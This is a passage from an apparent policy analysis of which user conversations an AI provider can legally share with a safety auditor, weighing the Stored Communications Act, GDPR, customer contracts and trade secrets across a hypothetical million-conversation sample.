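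The auditor might still want the million conversations for another reason, such as checking whether the company had overlooked a kind of dangerous request. Whose conversations they are then determines what the provider can hand over. In this hypothetical sample, 50,000 are transcripts of the provider's own agents.

| Source | Conversations | Main legal limit | What the auditor could get |
|---|---|---|---|
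| American consumers | 550,000 | Perhaps the Stored Communications Act, and the company's privacy promises | Counts from the auditor's own code, and a de-identified sample to read on site |
| European consumers | 250,000 | GDPR | Counts |
| Business customers | 150,000 | Contracts and both privacy laws | Counts if the contracts allow them, and text if the customer agrees |
| The provider's own agents | 50,000 | Trade secrets | The transcripts, on site |

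The agents' transcripts are the easiest to share with an auditor. Few members of the public appear in them, the framework has to cover internal use, and the Illinois law allows security rules to protect trade secrets but doesn't allow the provider to refuse access. The provider should let the auditor search all 50,000 transcripts on the provider's premises.

For the Europeans, the Illinois law doesn't count as a legal duty under the GDPR, which recognizes only duties in EU or member-state law. The provider would have to rely on its legitimate interests, which don't cover the health and other sensitive details in many conversations, so the defensible choice is to share a count. To share Marta's conversation, the provider would also need the pharmacy's permission, because the pharmacy is its customer.

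It is harder to say whether the provider can share the American consumers' conversations. The Illinois act leaves duties under other laws in place, and a state can't override a federal statute anyway. People whose messages a company unlawfully discloses can sue for at least $1,000 each. If the 550,000 conversations came from 400,000 people, the minimum would total $400 million, though some courts award it only to people who prove actual harm. The provider could argue that it is the recipient of the messages, or that it relied in good faith on the Illinois statute. I expect a cautious legal department to allow a reading room with a few thousand de-identified conversations, and to refuse to hand over a copy of all 550,000.

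The auditor would then have read text from one group of users and seen only counts for the rest. If the filter works worse in Swedish or Polish than in English, the auditor won't be able to tell from the sample it reads. The auditor can reduce the gap by testing the filter with its own questions in those languages, and should state in the report which groups it had only counts for.

The provider can make the next audit easier by changing its terms before 2028 so that American users clearly agree to let an independent auditor read a small de-identified sample. Consent is the safest exception in the Stored Communications Act. Users can also consent after sending their messages, but the provider would have to contact them for each audit, and many probably wouldn't reply.
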